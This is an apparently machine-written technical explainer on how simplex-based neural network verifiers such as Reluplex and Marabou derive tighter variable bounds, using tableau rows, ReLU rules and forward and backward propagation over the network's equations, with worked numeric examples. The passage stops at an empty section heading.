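# Tightening variable bounds from tableau rows and network equations in simplex-based neural network verifiers

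## How a simplex verifier represents a network and its bounds

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as specified on every input in some range, or finding an input where it fails. Testing cannot provide such a proof because the range contains infinitely many inputs. One family of verifiers represents the network as linear equations, plus a simple non-linear rule for each neuron, and looks for a solution with the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming (LP). These verifiers keep a lower and an upper bound for every variable. Bounds closer to the values the variable can actually take leave less to search, so the verifiers spend part of their time deriving tighter ones.

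Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) extended simplex to networks of rectified linear units in *Reluplex*, and used their solver of the same name to prove properties of an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance system. Marabou followed in 2019. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a from-scratch re-implementation of Reluplex with its own simplex engine, though Marabou's default search procedure has since changed.

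### What a verification query asks

A verification query consists of a network and a property of its inputs and outputs, and the verifier checks whether any input makes the property true. Usually the property is the negation of a requirement the user wants the network to meet. An input that satisfies the query (SAT) is then a counterexample, and if no such input exists (UNSAT), the network meets the requirement.

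The 45 collision-avoidance networks, for example, each take five measurements, such as the distance to an intruding aircraft, and score five advisories, where the lowest score marks the best action. A network should never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead, so the query is whether any input from that region gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score. Katz and colleagues checked two properties of this kind on 42 of the networks, and Reluplex returned UNSAT every time.

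Many verifiers now read queries in a common format, VNN-LIB. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) give a simple example query that consists of a lower and an upper bound for each input and one inequality between two outputs. They also point out that networks usually run in floating-point arithmetic, while solvers often treat their values as real numbers. The simplex method's algebra assumes real numbers.

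### Two variables for each neuron

A hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to the result. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the activation function ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Its graph consists of two straight pieces, called phases. In the active phase (x ≥ 0) the output equals the input, and in the inactive phase (x ≤ 0) the output is 0.

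Simplex can handle a neuron's weighted sum, which is a linear equation, but it cannot express the ReLU. Reluplex therefore gives each neuron two variables. The pre-activation variable b is the ReLU's input and appears in the equation that connects the neuron to the previous layer. The post-activation variable f is the ReLU's output and appears in the equations of the next layer. The constraint f = max(0, b) relates b and f, and the verifier stores these constraints separately from the linear equations.

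A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show nearly everything that matters about bounds. Its inputs x1 and x2 each range over [0, 1]. The pre-activation variables are p and q, the post-activation variables are f_p and f_q, and the output is y:

```
p = x1 + x2          f_p = max(0, p)
q = x1 − x2          f_q = max(0, q)
y = f_p + f_q
```

The network's exact output range is [0, 2]. Both inputs are non-negative, so p is too, and f_p = x1 + x2 everywhere. If x1 ≥ x2, then q is also non-negative, and y = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which lies between 0 and 2. If x1 < x2, then f_q = 0 and y = x1 + x2, which also lies between 0 and 2. Setting x1 = x2 = t gives y = 2t, so y takes every value in [0, 2] as t runs from 0 to 1. Any valid method for deriving bounds on y must return an interval that contains [0, 2], and the extra width of that interval measures how loose the bounds are.

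### The tableau and what a pivot preserves

The simplex engine stores its equations in a particular form, with one variable alone on the left and a combination of other variables on the right. To get there, Reluplex adds a fresh auxiliary variable to each equation and sets both of its bounds to 0. For the small network this gives three rows:

```
e1 = x1 + x2 − p
e2 = x1 − x2 − q
e3 = f_p + f_q − y
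```

Because e1 has to stay in [0, 0], the top row enforces x1 + x2 − p = 0, which is the neuron's weighted sum again. The encoder handles inequalities the same way. To require that some combination of variables is at most 7, it introduces an auxiliary variable equal to that combination, with an upper bound of 7 and no lower bound.

This set of rows is the tableau. The variables on the left (here e1, e2 and e3) are the basic variables, and all the others are non-basic. In general a row reads

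x_i = Σ c_j · x_j,

where x_i is basic and the sum runs over the non-basic variables.

A pivot exchanges one basic variable for one non-basic variable. Suppose x_i is to leave the left-hand side and x_j, whose coefficient c_j in that row is not zero, is to take its place. The engine solves the row for x_j,

x_j = x_i / c_j − Σ (c_k / c_j) · x_k, with k running over the other non-basic variables,

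and then substitutes this expression for x_j in all the other rows. Pivoting e1 with x1 in the small network turns the top row into x1 = e1 − x2 + p, and substitution turns the row for e2 into e2 = e1 − 2·x2 + p − q. A further pivot, of e2 with x2, gives this tableau:

```
x1 = ½p + ½q + ½e1 + ½e2
x2 = ½p − ½q + ½e1 − ½e2
e3 = f_p + f_q − y
```

With e1 and e2 at 0, the top row now makes x1 the average of p and q. This follows from the encoding, but no single equation of the original network expresses it. Pivots routinely produce such rows. Each row is a linear combination of the original equations, because a pivot only scales rows and adds them to one another, and these operations can always be undone. Katz and colleagues conclude that the assignments that satisfy the current tableau are exactly those that satisfied the initial one. Any bound that follows from a tableau row is therefore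 valid for the original query, however many pivots produced the row.

As it searches, the engine stores an assignment alongside the tableau, with one number for each variable. The assignment always satisfies the rows but may violate the bounds. The engine can change a non-basic variable directly, and the values of the basic variables then follow from their rows. To correct a basic variable that is out of bounds, the engine must first make it non-basic by pivoting.

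Suppose we want to know whether the small network can output 2.5 or more, so y has a lower bound of 2.5, and the hidden variables have no bounds yet except that f_p and f_q are non-negative. Every variable starts at 0. Because y is non-basic and below its lower bound, the engine raises it to 2.5, which lowers e3 to −2.5. The engine then pivots e3 with f_p and moves e3 back to 0, which raises f_p to 2.5. All the linear constraints now hold, but the ReLU constraint is violated because p is 0 and f_p is 2.5. Reluplex temporarily allows such violations, as simplex does with violated bounds, and repairs them one at a time. Here it can raise p to 2.5. This moves e1 away from 0, and when the engine pivots e1 with x1 to correct it, x1 rises to 2.5, above its upper bound of 1, so the search continues.

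No sequence of repairs can succeed in this case, because the true maximum is 2. To be sure of finishing, Reluplex needs another step.

### Case splits, and how bounds avoid them

When the solver has repaired the same ReLU too often (five times in the Reluplex experiments), it performs a case split, dividing the query into one part that assumes the ReLU is active and another that assumes it is inactive. In each part the ReLU constraint becomes linear, so simplex can handle it completely. If both parts are UNSAT, so is the original query. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) gives a machine-checked proof that the two parts together cover every solution of the original query.

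The obvious way to assume a ReLU active is to add the equation f = b. Adding an equation in mid-search is expensive, though, because the engine must recompute its tableau from scratch. Current versions of Marabou avoid this with one more auxiliary variable for each ReLU, a = f − b, which the encoder adds before the search begins. It is never negative: in the active phase it equals 0, and in the inactive phase it equals −b. With this variable in place, as Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, set out, each side of a split is only a change of bounds:

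- active: b ≥ 0 and a ≤ 0
- inactive: b ≤ 0 and f ≤ 0

Wu and colleagues report that avoiding new equations in this way cut the running time of Marabou's simplex engine by more than half. It also saves memory, since the solver no longer has to store a copy of the tableau at each split to backtrack. In the small network, the two extra variables are a_p = f_p − p and a_q = f_q − q, and each adds one row to the tableau.

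Each split can lead to further splits, so the search forms a tree. With n undecided ReLUs, the tree can have 2^n leaves, or about 10^90 for a collision-avoidance network with 300 ReLUs. The verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Real runs stay far below this limit but can still be long. For the hardest property that Reluplex proved for most of the networks, 41 networks took a total of about 1.5 million splits and four and a half days of computing.

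One way bounds shrink this tree is by fixing a ReLU's phase before the solver splits on it. If the lower bound of b is positive, the ReLU is active in every remaining solution, and the solver can replace f = max(0, b) with f = b. If the upper bound of b is zero or negative, the ReLU is inactive and f = 0. A lower bound of exactly 0 is also enough to fix the active phase, because the two phases agree at b = 0. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) use this case in their worked example for *PICID*, a verifier built on Marabou. The same case arises in the small network, where p can never fall below 0, so its ReLU needs no split. The other ReLU may still need one, since the true range of q is −1 to 1, so the tree has at most two leaves instead of four.

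The other saving comes from contradictions. If the solver derives a lower bound that exceeds the upper bound of the same variable, no assignment can satisfy the current branch, and the solver closes it at once. In the earlier query y ≥ 2.5, if the ReLU on q is inactive, then f_q is at most 0 and f_p is at most 2, so y is at most 2, which contradicts its lower bound of 2.5. Sometimes a split before the latest one already caused the contradiction. Katz and colleagues give the example of a solver that is eight splits deep when it finds a contradiction already caused by split 5, so it can undo splits 8, 7 and 6 together.

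*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) proves that whenever simplex returns UNSAT, some variable has a lower bound above its upper bound, either in the query itself or through bounds that a tableau row implies. For the linear part of a query, simplex therefore fails to find a solution exactly when such a contradiction can be found.

### Carrying bounds across a ReLU

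In the small network's three original equations, p appears with the inputs and f_p appears with the output. No equation contains both, and no linear combination of the equations relates them. With linear reasoning alone, a tighter bound on an input can therefore improve only the bounds of p and q. To carry the improvement to f_p and f_q, and then to y, the verifier needs rules that come from the ReLU itself.

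Isac and colleagues (2022) list five such rules. The verifier applies a rule only when the new bound is tighter than the current one.

| If the verifier knows | it may set | because |
|---|---|---|
| a positive lower bound on f | the lower bound of b to the same value | a positive output means the ReLU is active, so b = f |
| a positive lower bound on b | the lower bound of f to the same value | a positive input means the same |
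| any upper bound on f | the upper bound of b to the same value | b never exceeds f |
| an upper bound on b that is zero or negative | the upper bound of f to 0 | the ReLU is inactive |
| a positive upper bound on b | the upper bound of f to the same value | f is either b or 0 |

An implementation needs to check the conditions in the left-hand column. A lower bound of 0 on f gives no information about b, because f is 0 for every negative b, and copying the 0 to b would wrongly declare the ReLU active. A negative lower bound on b must not be copied to f, which already has the tighter bound 0. Upper bounds pass in both directions with fewer restrictions. With p in [0, 2] and q in [−1, 1], the rules together with f ≥ 0 put f_p in [0, 2] and f_q in [0, 1]. If a later step lowers the upper bound of f_q to 0.5, the upper bound of q also drops to 0.5, and linear equations can then tighten the bounds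 of variables closer to the inputs.

The auxiliary variable a = f − b does put b and f into one linear equation, f = b + a, but this equation is only as informative as the bounds on a. Isac and colleagues initially set the upper bound of a to the upper bound of f minus the lower bound of b, which for q is 1 − (−1) = 2. Linear reasoning then gives f_q ≤ 1 + 2 = 3, whereas the ReLU rule gives f_q ≤ 1. The lower bound on a is more useful because a ≥ 0 gives b ≤ f, from which the third rule in the table follows directly.

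For this encoding, Desmartin and colleagues list eight ReLU rules that Marabou uses, several of which set bounds on a. For example, a positive lower bound on f or a non-negative lower bound on b sets the upper bound of a to 0. The equation f = b + a then reduces to f = b, which is enough to carry every later bound between the two variables. A positive lower bound on a means the ReLU is inactive, so the upper bound of f becomes 0. If the lower bound of b is zero or negative, its absolute value becomes an upper bound on a. For q, this lowers the bound from the 2 above to 1. The theorem prover Imandra proved all eight rules sound automatically.

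## Deriving bounds from one tableau row

The ReLU rules can only pass on bounds that the verifier already has for b or f. New bounds on those variables come from linear equations, and the equations the simplex engine has at hand during the search are its tableau rows. Row tightening means deriving a bound on one variable of such an equation from the bounds of the others. A row with four variables is enough to show it:

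```
x4 = 2·x1 − 3·x2 + x3

x1 in [0, 1]    x2 in [0, 2]    x3 in [1, 4]    x4 in [−10, −2]
```

The right-hand side is smallest when x1 and x3 are as small as possible and x2, which the row subtracts, is as large as possible. That gives 2·0 − 3·2 + 1 = −5, so the verifier can raise x4's lower bound from −10 to −5. The largest possible value is 2·1 − 3·0 + 4 = 6, which doesn't improve on x4's existing upper bound of −2.

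### The two rules

Katz and colleagues state this step as two rules, deriveLowerBound and deriveUpperBound. Write l(x) and u(x) for the current lower and upper bounds of a variable x. For a basic variable x_i with the row x_i = Σ c_j · x_j, the rules compute:

```
new l(x_i) = Σ c_j · l(x_j) over positive c_j  +  Σ c_j · u(x_j) over negative c_j
new u(x_i) = Σ c_j · u(x_j) over positive c_j  +  Σ c_j · l(x_j) over negative c_j
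```

Each rule applies only if the result is strictly tighter than the bound x_i already has.

The sign of a variable's coefficient decides which of its bounds to use. If an implementation ignored the sign and used every variable's lower bound to compute the lower bound of x4, it would get 2·0 − 3·0 + 1 = 1. This is above x4's upper bound of −2, so the solver would close the branch as contradictory. But x1 = 0, x2 = 1, x3 = 1 and x4 = −2 satisfy the row and all the bounds, so the solver might have missed a counterexample. In the SMT solver cvc5, King, Preiner and Deters make the choice with one comparison. Their code uses a variable's upper bound exactly when "we want an upper bound" and "the coefficient is positive" are both true or both false.

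Most neurons add a constant to their weighted sum, but the rows have no constant term, so the encoding moves the constant into the bounds of the auxiliary variable. For a neuron p = x1 + x2 + 0.5, the row is e1 = x1 + x2 − p, as before, but both bounds of e1 are now −0.5 instead of 0. A loop that skips auxiliary variables because they are fixed would omit the constant and derive incorrect bounds.

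### Why the derived bounds are sound

A derived bound is sound if it excludes no solution, where a solution is an assignment that satisfies the original equations, the ReLU constraints and the current bounds. Let s be any solution, with s_j its value for x_j. Pivots preserve the set of assignments that satisfy the equations, so s satisfies the current row, s_i = Σ c_j · s_j. We compare this sum with the new lower bound term by term.

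- If c_j is positive, then s_j ≥ l(x_j) gives c_j · s_j ≥ c_j · l(x_j).
- If c_j is negative, then s_j ≤ u(x_j) gives c_j · s_j ≥ c_j · u(x_j), because multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality.

Adding these inequalities shows that s_i is at least the new lower bound. A symmetric argument proves the upper bound. Since s also lies within the updated bounds, the same reasoning applies to the next derivation and, by induction, to any number of them. Katz and colleagues extend the induction across case splits by considering, for each solution, a branch that contains it.

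This proof does not use the engine's current assignment, so the derived bounds are correct even when that assignment violates bounds or ReLU constraints. The proof does require that the row follows from the original equations and that the starting bounds hold for every solution in the current branch. A bound derived after a split may depend on the assumption made at that split, so the solver has to withdraw it when it leaves the branch. This takes little computation, because the solver saves the old bound on a stack before overwriting it and restores it when backtracking. It does not need to undo any pivots, since the later tableau is also valid in the earlier state.

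### From SMT solvers to Reluplex

Reluplex took the technique from work on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), the problem of deciding whether a logical formula about numbers or other data can be true. An SMT solver chooses truth values for the formula's atoms, which are simple statements such as x ≤ 3, and an arithmetic solver checks whether the chosen atoms can all be true at once. Dutertre and de Moura presented a simplex-based arithmetic solver in *A Fast Linear-Arithmetic Solver for DPLL(T)* (2006). Their algorithm later became the de facto standard for linear reasoning in SMT, according to King and Barrett's *Simplex with Sum of Infeasibilities for SMT*.

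Dutertre and de Moura describe how to derive bounds from a row in only a short paragraph, under the name "bound refinement". They note that a computed bound may be weaker than the current one, or infinite, and that the method works on any linear combination of the original equations, even one that is not currently a tableau row. Reluplex cites King's doctoral thesis, *Effective Algorithms for the Satisfiability of Quantifier-Free Formulas* (2014), for its rules. The thesis describes the same kind of solver in detail, including its data structures.

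SMT solvers use the technique sparingly because a new bound helps them when it settles an atom in the formula, and many bounds settle none. Dutertre and de Moura also had evidence that searching for every implied atom can take too much computation. They ran their earlier solver, Simplics, on a standard set of real-arithmetic benchmarks without deriving any implied atoms, with a fast, incomplete method that never pivots, and with a complete method that does. The incomplete method was clearly better than either alternative. Neural network verifiers have more reason to derive bounds, because any tighter bound may save a split. Katz and colleagues give this as their reason for accepting the overhead.

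### Solving the row for its other variables

The two Reluplex rules bound only the basic variable, but an equation restricts all of its variables. Solving the example row for x2 gives

x2 = (2·x1 + x3 − x4) / 3.

The row now subtracts x4, which is at most −2, so the smallest value of the right-hand side is (2·0 + 1 + 2) / 3 = 1. The lower bound of x2 therefore rises from 0 to 1. In a verifier, a restriction on an output can tighten the bounds of variables closer to the inputs in the same way.

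To solve the row for each variable in turn, King computes the total of the row once and then removes only that variable's term. Adding up the other terms afresh for each of n variables would take about n² operations for each direction.

Start by moving everything to one side, so that the row reads Σ a_j · x_j = 0 and the basic variable has the coefficient −1. Within its bounds, each term a_j · x_j has a smallest value, low_j, and a largest value, high_j. The procedure is then:

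```
L = sum of all low_j
H = sum of all high_j

for each variable x_j in the row:
    a_j · x_j is at most  low_j − L
    a_j · x_j is at least high_j − H
    divide both by a_j, and swap them if a_j is negative
    keep a result only if it is tighter than the current bound
```

These bounds hold because the terms add up to 0, so each term equals minus the sum of the others. That sum is at least L − low_j, so the term is at most low_j − L. The same argument with H gives the lower bound.

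In the example, the smallest values add up to L = 2 + 0 − 6 + 1 = −3, and the largest to H = 10 + 2 + 0 + 4 = 16. The results for all four variables are:

| Term | Smallest and largest value | Range the row allows for the term | Range for the variable | Current bounds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −x4 | 2 and 10 | −6 to 5 | −5 to 6 | −10 to −2 | x4 ≥ −5 |
| 2·x1 | 0 and 2 | −14 to 3 | −7 to 1.5 | 0 to 1 | none |
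| −3·x2 | −6 and 0 | −16 to −3 | 1 to 5⅓ | 0 to 2 | x2 ≥ 1 |
| x3 | 1 and 4 | −12 to 4 | −12 to 4 | 1 to 4 | none |

Computing the two totals takes about 2n multiplications, and each variable then needs a fixed amount of work. For a row with 300 variables, the totals take 600 multiplications, while solving the row separately for each variable takes roughly 180,000. The solver Z3 also works from a row's total. Nachmanson and Bjorner (2017) describe a single loop over the row that uses the variables' bounds to find both the smallest and largest values of the sum.

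The totals also show in advance which variables' bounds can be tightened. Since L is −3, no term can rise more than 3 above its smallest value without making the sum positive. Since H is 16, no term can fall more than 16 below its largest value without making the sum negative. A term whose range is 3 or less therefore cannot yield a better bound in either direction. The ranges of the four terms are 8, 2, 6 and 3, so only x4 and x2 get tighter bounds, and an implementation can skip the division for the other two.

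Processing the same row again would not tighten any bound further. Four solutions of the row, written as (x1, x2, x3, x4), show this: (0, 1, 1, −2), (0, 2, 1, −5), (0, 2, 4, −2) and (1, 2, 1, −3). Together they include both ends of every variable's new range, so no valid method could shrink any range using this row alone. The same holds for every linear equation that has a solution within its bounds. The sum of the other terms takes every value between its smallest and its largest, so every value left in a variable's range belongs to some solution. Further tightening requires another equation, a ReLU rule or a split.

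For the same reason, refreshing L and H partway through the row does not help unless something else changes a bound. An implementation that does refresh them must also refresh the stored terms. For example, raising the lower bound of x4 to −5 lowers H from 16 to 11. Subtracting the old largest value of −x4, which was 10, from the new H would give 1 as the largest sum of the other three terms, although they can add up to 6. The resulting bound x4 ≤ 1 does not follow from the row and the bounds of x1, x2 and x3. The opposite mistake, subtracting a new term from an old total, only makes the bound looser.

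### Missing bounds

At the start of a search, many variables have no finite bounds. The smallest total L needs a lower bound for every variable with a positive coefficient and an upper bound for every variable with a negative one, while H needs the opposite bounds. King counts the missing bounds separately for each total, and there are three cases:

- If no bound is missing, the total can yield a bound for every variable in the row.
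- If exactly one is missing, the total can yield a bound only for the variable that lacks it. The sum for any other variable would include the infinite term.
- If two or more are missing, the total yields nothing.

The small network from earlier shows the last two cases. At first, the inputs lie in [0, 1], f_p and f_q are at least 0, and the hidden variables and y have no other bounds. In the row e1 = x1 + x2 − p, the smallest and largest totals each lack only the term for p, so the row puts p in [0, 2]. In e3 = f_p + f_q − y, the smallest total lacks only the upper bound of y, so the row yields y ≥ 0. The largest total lacks three bounds (the upper bounds of f_p and f_q and the lower bound of y), so it yields nothing, and y still has no upper bound. Once the ReLU rules have given f_p ≤ 2 and f_q ≤ 1, the same row yields y ≤ 3.

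An implementation should store each total as a finite sum and a count of infinite terms. If it added floating-point infinities instead, removing the infinite term would mean computing ∞ − ∞, which gives "not a number". Every test of whether that result is smaller or larger than the current bound fails, so the implementation would silently lose the only bound that the total could provide.

Checking for missing bounds first can save most of the work. According to execution counts published with the cvc5 code, its check ran about 2.9 million times and found a missing bound in all but 1,746 cases, after looking at about five entries on average. But missing bounds soon become rare in a verifier with bounded inputs, because every neuron has finite bounds once bounds have passed forward through the layers.

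### Zero and tiny coefficients

The loop must skip variables with coefficient 0. They contribute nothing to the row, 0 · ∞ is undefined if a variable has no bound, and solving the row for such a variable would mean dividing by 0. Solvers that store only the non-zero entries of a row skip these variables automatically.

Coefficients close to 0 need more care, particularly in floating-point arithmetic, where rounding during pivots can leave a coefficient of 10⁻¹⁷ that should be exactly 0. Dividing by a tiny coefficient magnifies any error in the totals. If the coefficient is 10⁻¹² and a total is wrong by 10⁻¹⁰, the derived bound is wrong by 100. Katz and colleagues avoid pivots that invert extremely small numbers, and the same caution makes sense when solving a row for a variable.

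It is always sound for the verifier to skip deriving a bound for a variable with a tiny coefficient, and this rarely gives up much, because the term's range is usually too small to pass the test against L and H. But the verifier must still include the term in the totals when it bounds the other variables. Omitting the term changes the equation, and the change can be arbitrarily large if the variable has no finite bound. One unbounded variable with a coefficient of 10⁻¹⁷ therefore stops the row from yielding bounds on any other variable, unless the verifier can establish that the true coefficient is 0.

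### Recording a bound or a contradiction

Dutertre and de Moura's procedure for recording a bound fits derived bounds as well. For a new lower bound, it does the following:

1. If the new bound is not above the current lower bound, ignore it.
2. If it is above the variable's upper bound, report a contradiction.
3. Otherwise store it. If the variable is non-basic and its current value is now too low, move the value up to the bound and recompute the basic variables.

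The last step can repair the assignment without a pivot. Suppose the engine has x1 = 0, x2 = 0 and x3 = 1 in the example. The row then gives x4 = 1, which is above its upper bound of −2. Deriving x2 ≥ 1 forces the engine to raise x2 to 1. This lowers x4 by 3, to −2, so all four variables are now within their bounds.

The solver can detect a contradiction even more quickly from the totals L and H. The terms must add up to 0, so if L is positive or H is negative, the row has no solution within the bounds. In the example, lowering the upper bound of x4 from −2 to −6 raises L from −3 to 1, so the solver can close the branch without solving the row for any variable.

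Simplex would find the same contradiction, but only after a pivot that the totals make unnecessary. When a basic variable is above its upper bound, simplex's failure test succeeds only if no non-basic variable in its row can move to lower it. All the non-basic variables must then already be at the bounds that make the row as small as possible, so the basic variable's current value equals the lower bound that row tightening would derive. Starting from the same assignment, with x4 at 1 and an upper bound of −6, the engine exchanges x4 with x2 and sets x4 to −6. This raises x2 to 2⅓, above its upper bound of 2. Only then are x1, x3 and x4 all at the bounds that make x2 smallest, and the failure test succeeds.

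Derived bounds are sound whatever the current assignment is, but the assignment can be used to skip some derivations. If it satisfies every row and every bound, no derived bound can exclude it. So if a variable's value equals one of its bounds, that bound cannot be tightened, and King skips it. This shortcut remains valid in a verifier when the assignment violates some ReLU constraints, because row tightening uses only the linear equations and the bounds.

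### What it costs to obtain a row

Tightening bounds from a tableau row takes little computation once the row is available, but obtaining the row can take more, depending on how the simplex engine stores its equations.

King's solver stores the whole tableau and keeps the non-zero entries of each row in a linked list, so reading a row takes time proportional to the number of those entries. Pivots take more time because each one must rewrite every row that contains the variable about to become basic, whether or not the solver uses that row to tighten bounds.

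Marabou's engine uses the revised simplex method, which leaves the original equations unchanged. It writes them as a matrix A with one column for each variable, and keeps a factorised form of the basis matrix B, which consists of the columns of the basic variables. The engine doesn't store the tableau, but computes a row when it needs one. The commercial LP solver Gurobi has a routine, *GRBBinvRowi*, that returns a single tableau row, which its documentation defines as row i of B⁻¹A.

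Computing that row takes two steps. The engine first solves a system of linear equations with B to find a multiplier for each original equation, and then adds up the multiplied equations. In the small network, with x1 and x2 basic, the row for x1 has the multipliers ½ and ½:

```
½ · (x1 + x2 − p − e1) + ½ · (x1 − x2 − q − e2) = 0

x1 = ½p + ½q + ½e1 + ½e2
```

Two pivots produced this same row earlier. The multipliers also record how the row follows from the network, so a proof of the derived bound can use them.

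In a larger network, the second step can involve many numbers. Each collision-avoidance network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five outputs, which gives 305 equations with 13,000 weights. Forming one tableau row may require one multiplication per weight. In Reluplex's encoding, the finished row has at most 611 terms, including the basic variable, so tightening it takes far less computation than forming it. Computing all 305 rows just to tighten them could take about four million multiplications, in addition to solving 305 systems of equations.

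When a basic variable is out of bounds, the engine has to examine its row to find a non-basic variable that can take its place. The row is then already in memory, so the only extra work is the tightening itself. The verifier can tighten this row before or after the pivot, because the pivot only solves the equation for a different variable, and the procedure with the two totals gives the same bounds in either form.

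Reluplex used the open-source solver GLPK as its simplex engine. Katz and colleagues modified GLPK so that Reluplex could use the tableau rows GLPK had computed to tighten bounds. After every pivot, Reluplex used the row the pivot had produced to tighten the bounds of the variable that had just become basic. It went through the full tableau far less often.

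## Using the network's original equations

A verifier has the network's own equations before the first pivot, and they stay the same throughout the search. Row tightening works on them just as it does on tableau rows, because it needs only a linear equation and bounds on its variables. There is one original equation for each neuron. With incoming weights w_1 to w_n and a constant c, it reads:

```
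b = w_1·f_1 + w_2·f_2 + ... + w_n·f_n + c
```

In the first hidden layer, network inputs replace the f variables, and in the output layer, an output replaces b. The fixed auxiliary variable in each equation supplies the constant c.

Solving this equation for b gives bounds on a neuron from the bounds of the layer before it. Solving it for one of the f variables gives bounds on a neuron in that earlier layer, using the bounds on b.

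### From the inputs to the output

*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) gives a small example of the forward direction. An output neuron computes 3 times one hidden value, which lies in [200, 210], plus 4 times another, which lies in [20, 21]. The output is at least 3·200 + 4·20 = 680 and at most 3·210 + 4·21 = 714. In a ReLU network, the verifier does this for every neuron in a layer, uses the ReLU rules to turn the bounds on b into bounds on f, and moves on to the next layer. This is interval bound propagation, which *Verified SHAP* (2026) describes as one of the simplest ways to bound a network. A verifier that already tightens rows can do this without extra code by processing the original equations in layer order.

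The order of updates affects how quickly bounds propagate. *An Algorithm-Independent Measure of Progress for Linear Constraint Propagation* (2021) points out that an algorithm may need fewer rounds if it applies each new bound immediately rather than at the end of the round. With immediate updates in layer order, one round propagates the input bounds to the outputs. If the algorithm applies updates only at the end of each round, a collision-avoidance network needs at least seven rounds, one for each layer of equations.

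A forward sweep does not use the query's constraints on the output. On the small network, it gives y in [0, 3] whether or not the query includes the constraint y ≥ 2.5. The two ranges overlap, so the verifier finds no contradiction, although the true maximum of y is 2.

### From the output to the inputs

The backward direction makes use of that demand. After the forward sweep, f_p lies in [0, 2], f_q in [0, 1] and y in [2.5, 3]. The verifier then works back through the equations:

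1. Solving y = f_p + f_q for each term gives f_p ≥ 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 and f_q ≥ 2.5 − 2 = 0.5.
2. Both lower bounds are positive, so the ReLU rules copy them to the pre-activation variables: p ≥ 1.5 and q ≥ 0.5. Both ReLUs must be active.
3. From p = x1 + x2, each input is at least 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.
4. From q = x1 − x2, x1 is at least 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and x2 is at most 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

Only x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5 remain. Another forward sweep gives p = 1.5, q = 0.5 and y = 2, which contradicts y ≥ 2.5. The verifier has shown that the query is UNSAT, without using a pivot or a case split. Refuting a lower bound closer to the true maximum of y takes longer. With y ≥ 2.1, the same steps lower the upper bound of y only from 3 to 2.8, and reaching a contradiction takes several more rounds.

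A toy network that Isac and colleagues use to illustrate proofs shows the same effect. It has two ReLUs in sequence, with b2 = −2·f1 and y = f2, and the query requires y ≥ 0.25. Their example proof splits on both ReLUs, but backward tightening needs neither split. Since f2 ≥ 0.25, b2 ≥ 0.25 too. The equation for b2 then gives f1 ≤ −0.125, which is impossible because a ReLU's output can't be negative.

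Albool and Shoukry (2026), in *BernBRS*, prove that the backward step is sound for a whole layer. Their networks use polynomials instead of ReLUs as activation functions, but the step uses only the weighted sums. Each post-activation variable appears in the equation of every neuron it feeds, so each of those equations may bound it. The verifier keeps the tightest lower and upper bounds, and if the lower bound exceeds the upper, no solution exists. A property often limits an output on one side only, and the step can then derive bounds only from that limit.

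Forets and Schilling trace the combination of forward and backward sweeps to a 1994 report by Sebastian Thrun. In *The inverse problem for neural networks* (2023), they repeated Thrun's experiments on a small network trained to approximate exclusive-or, with two inputs between 0 and 1. In one experiment, they confined the first input to a narrow interval and required an output of at least 0.5. A forward sweep alone put the output between 0.5 and 0.94. Adding backward sweeps lowered the upper bound to 0.86 and shrank the second input's range from [0, 1] to [0, 0.41].

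That network uses the sigmoid, which is strictly increasing, so a bound on a neuron's output always gives a bound on its input. With ReLUs, the backward sweep can stall at an activation, because f ≥ 0 gives no information about b.

### When the backward direction helps

Let l be the lower bound on b, and H the largest value that the right-hand side of the neuron's equation can reach within the current bounds. As with any row, the equation improves the bound on a term only if that term's range is wider than H − l. In the step from y to f_p and f_q, H was 3 and l was 2.5, so H − l was 0.5. The terms had ranges of 2 and 1, so the bounds on both improved. An upper bound on b works the same way, but the gap is measured from the smallest value of the right-hand side to that bound.

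This condition is hard to meet in a wide layer. Suppose a neuron has 50 incoming terms whose ranges all have width r. The forward range of b then has width 50·r, and a new lower bound on b tightens a term's range only if it falls within the top 2% of b's range. A case split that sets b ≥ 0 usually leaves much more than 2% of the range above zero. Improvement is easier for the terms with the widest ranges when the weights are unequal, and it is also easier in layers with few inputs. In the first hidden layer of a collision-avoidance network, which has five inputs, the new bound must fall within the top 20%.

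If b's bounds come only from the forward use of the same equation, solving that equation backward gives no tighter bounds. When the new information comes from the property, one sweep in each direction may not be enough. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023) explains, for a related method, that a condition on the output makes each layer's bounds depend on those of later layers, so a single forward pass can no longer determine them.

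A verifier can find tighter bounds in the backward direction by considering many equations at once. *Scalable Verification of GNN-based Job Schedulers* (2022), which concerns neural networks that assign jobs to computers, describes a backward pass that refines the bounds of each neuron by solving linear programs. Marabou offers this analysis as an option. It can find bounds that no single equation implies, but solving linear programs takes more computation than row tightening, which uses a few multiplications and a division.

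### Marabou's preprocessing

Marabou runs row tightening on the original equations before its search begins. Wu and colleagues describe a preprocessing stage that repeatedly propagates bounds over all the query's constraints, both the linear equations and the ReLUs.

This process also removes some ReLU constraints. In the small network, p is never negative, so the preprocessor can remove the ReLU constraint on p and merge p and f_p into one variable. It also eliminates any variable that turns out to be constant. These changes renumber the variables, so Marabou keeps a map from the old numbers to the new ones to report a counterexample in terms of the original query.

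Bounds found during preprocessing are more useful than bounds found later because they don't depend on any case split. They hold in every branch of the search, so the solver never has to retract them. When the preprocessor removes a ReLU, the solver doesn't have to handle it in any branch.

The preprocessing stage already existed in Marabou 1.0, where it could take long enough to slow down the whole verifier. Wu and colleagues report that version 2.0 runs this stage about 60 times faster, which they attribute to a better data structure. They also compared complete runs of version 2.0 and an early version on 745 queries. Version 2.0 was at least twice as fast on 428 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263, but the comparison does not separate the effect of preprocessing from that of the other changes to the solver.

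### The same solutions can give different bounds

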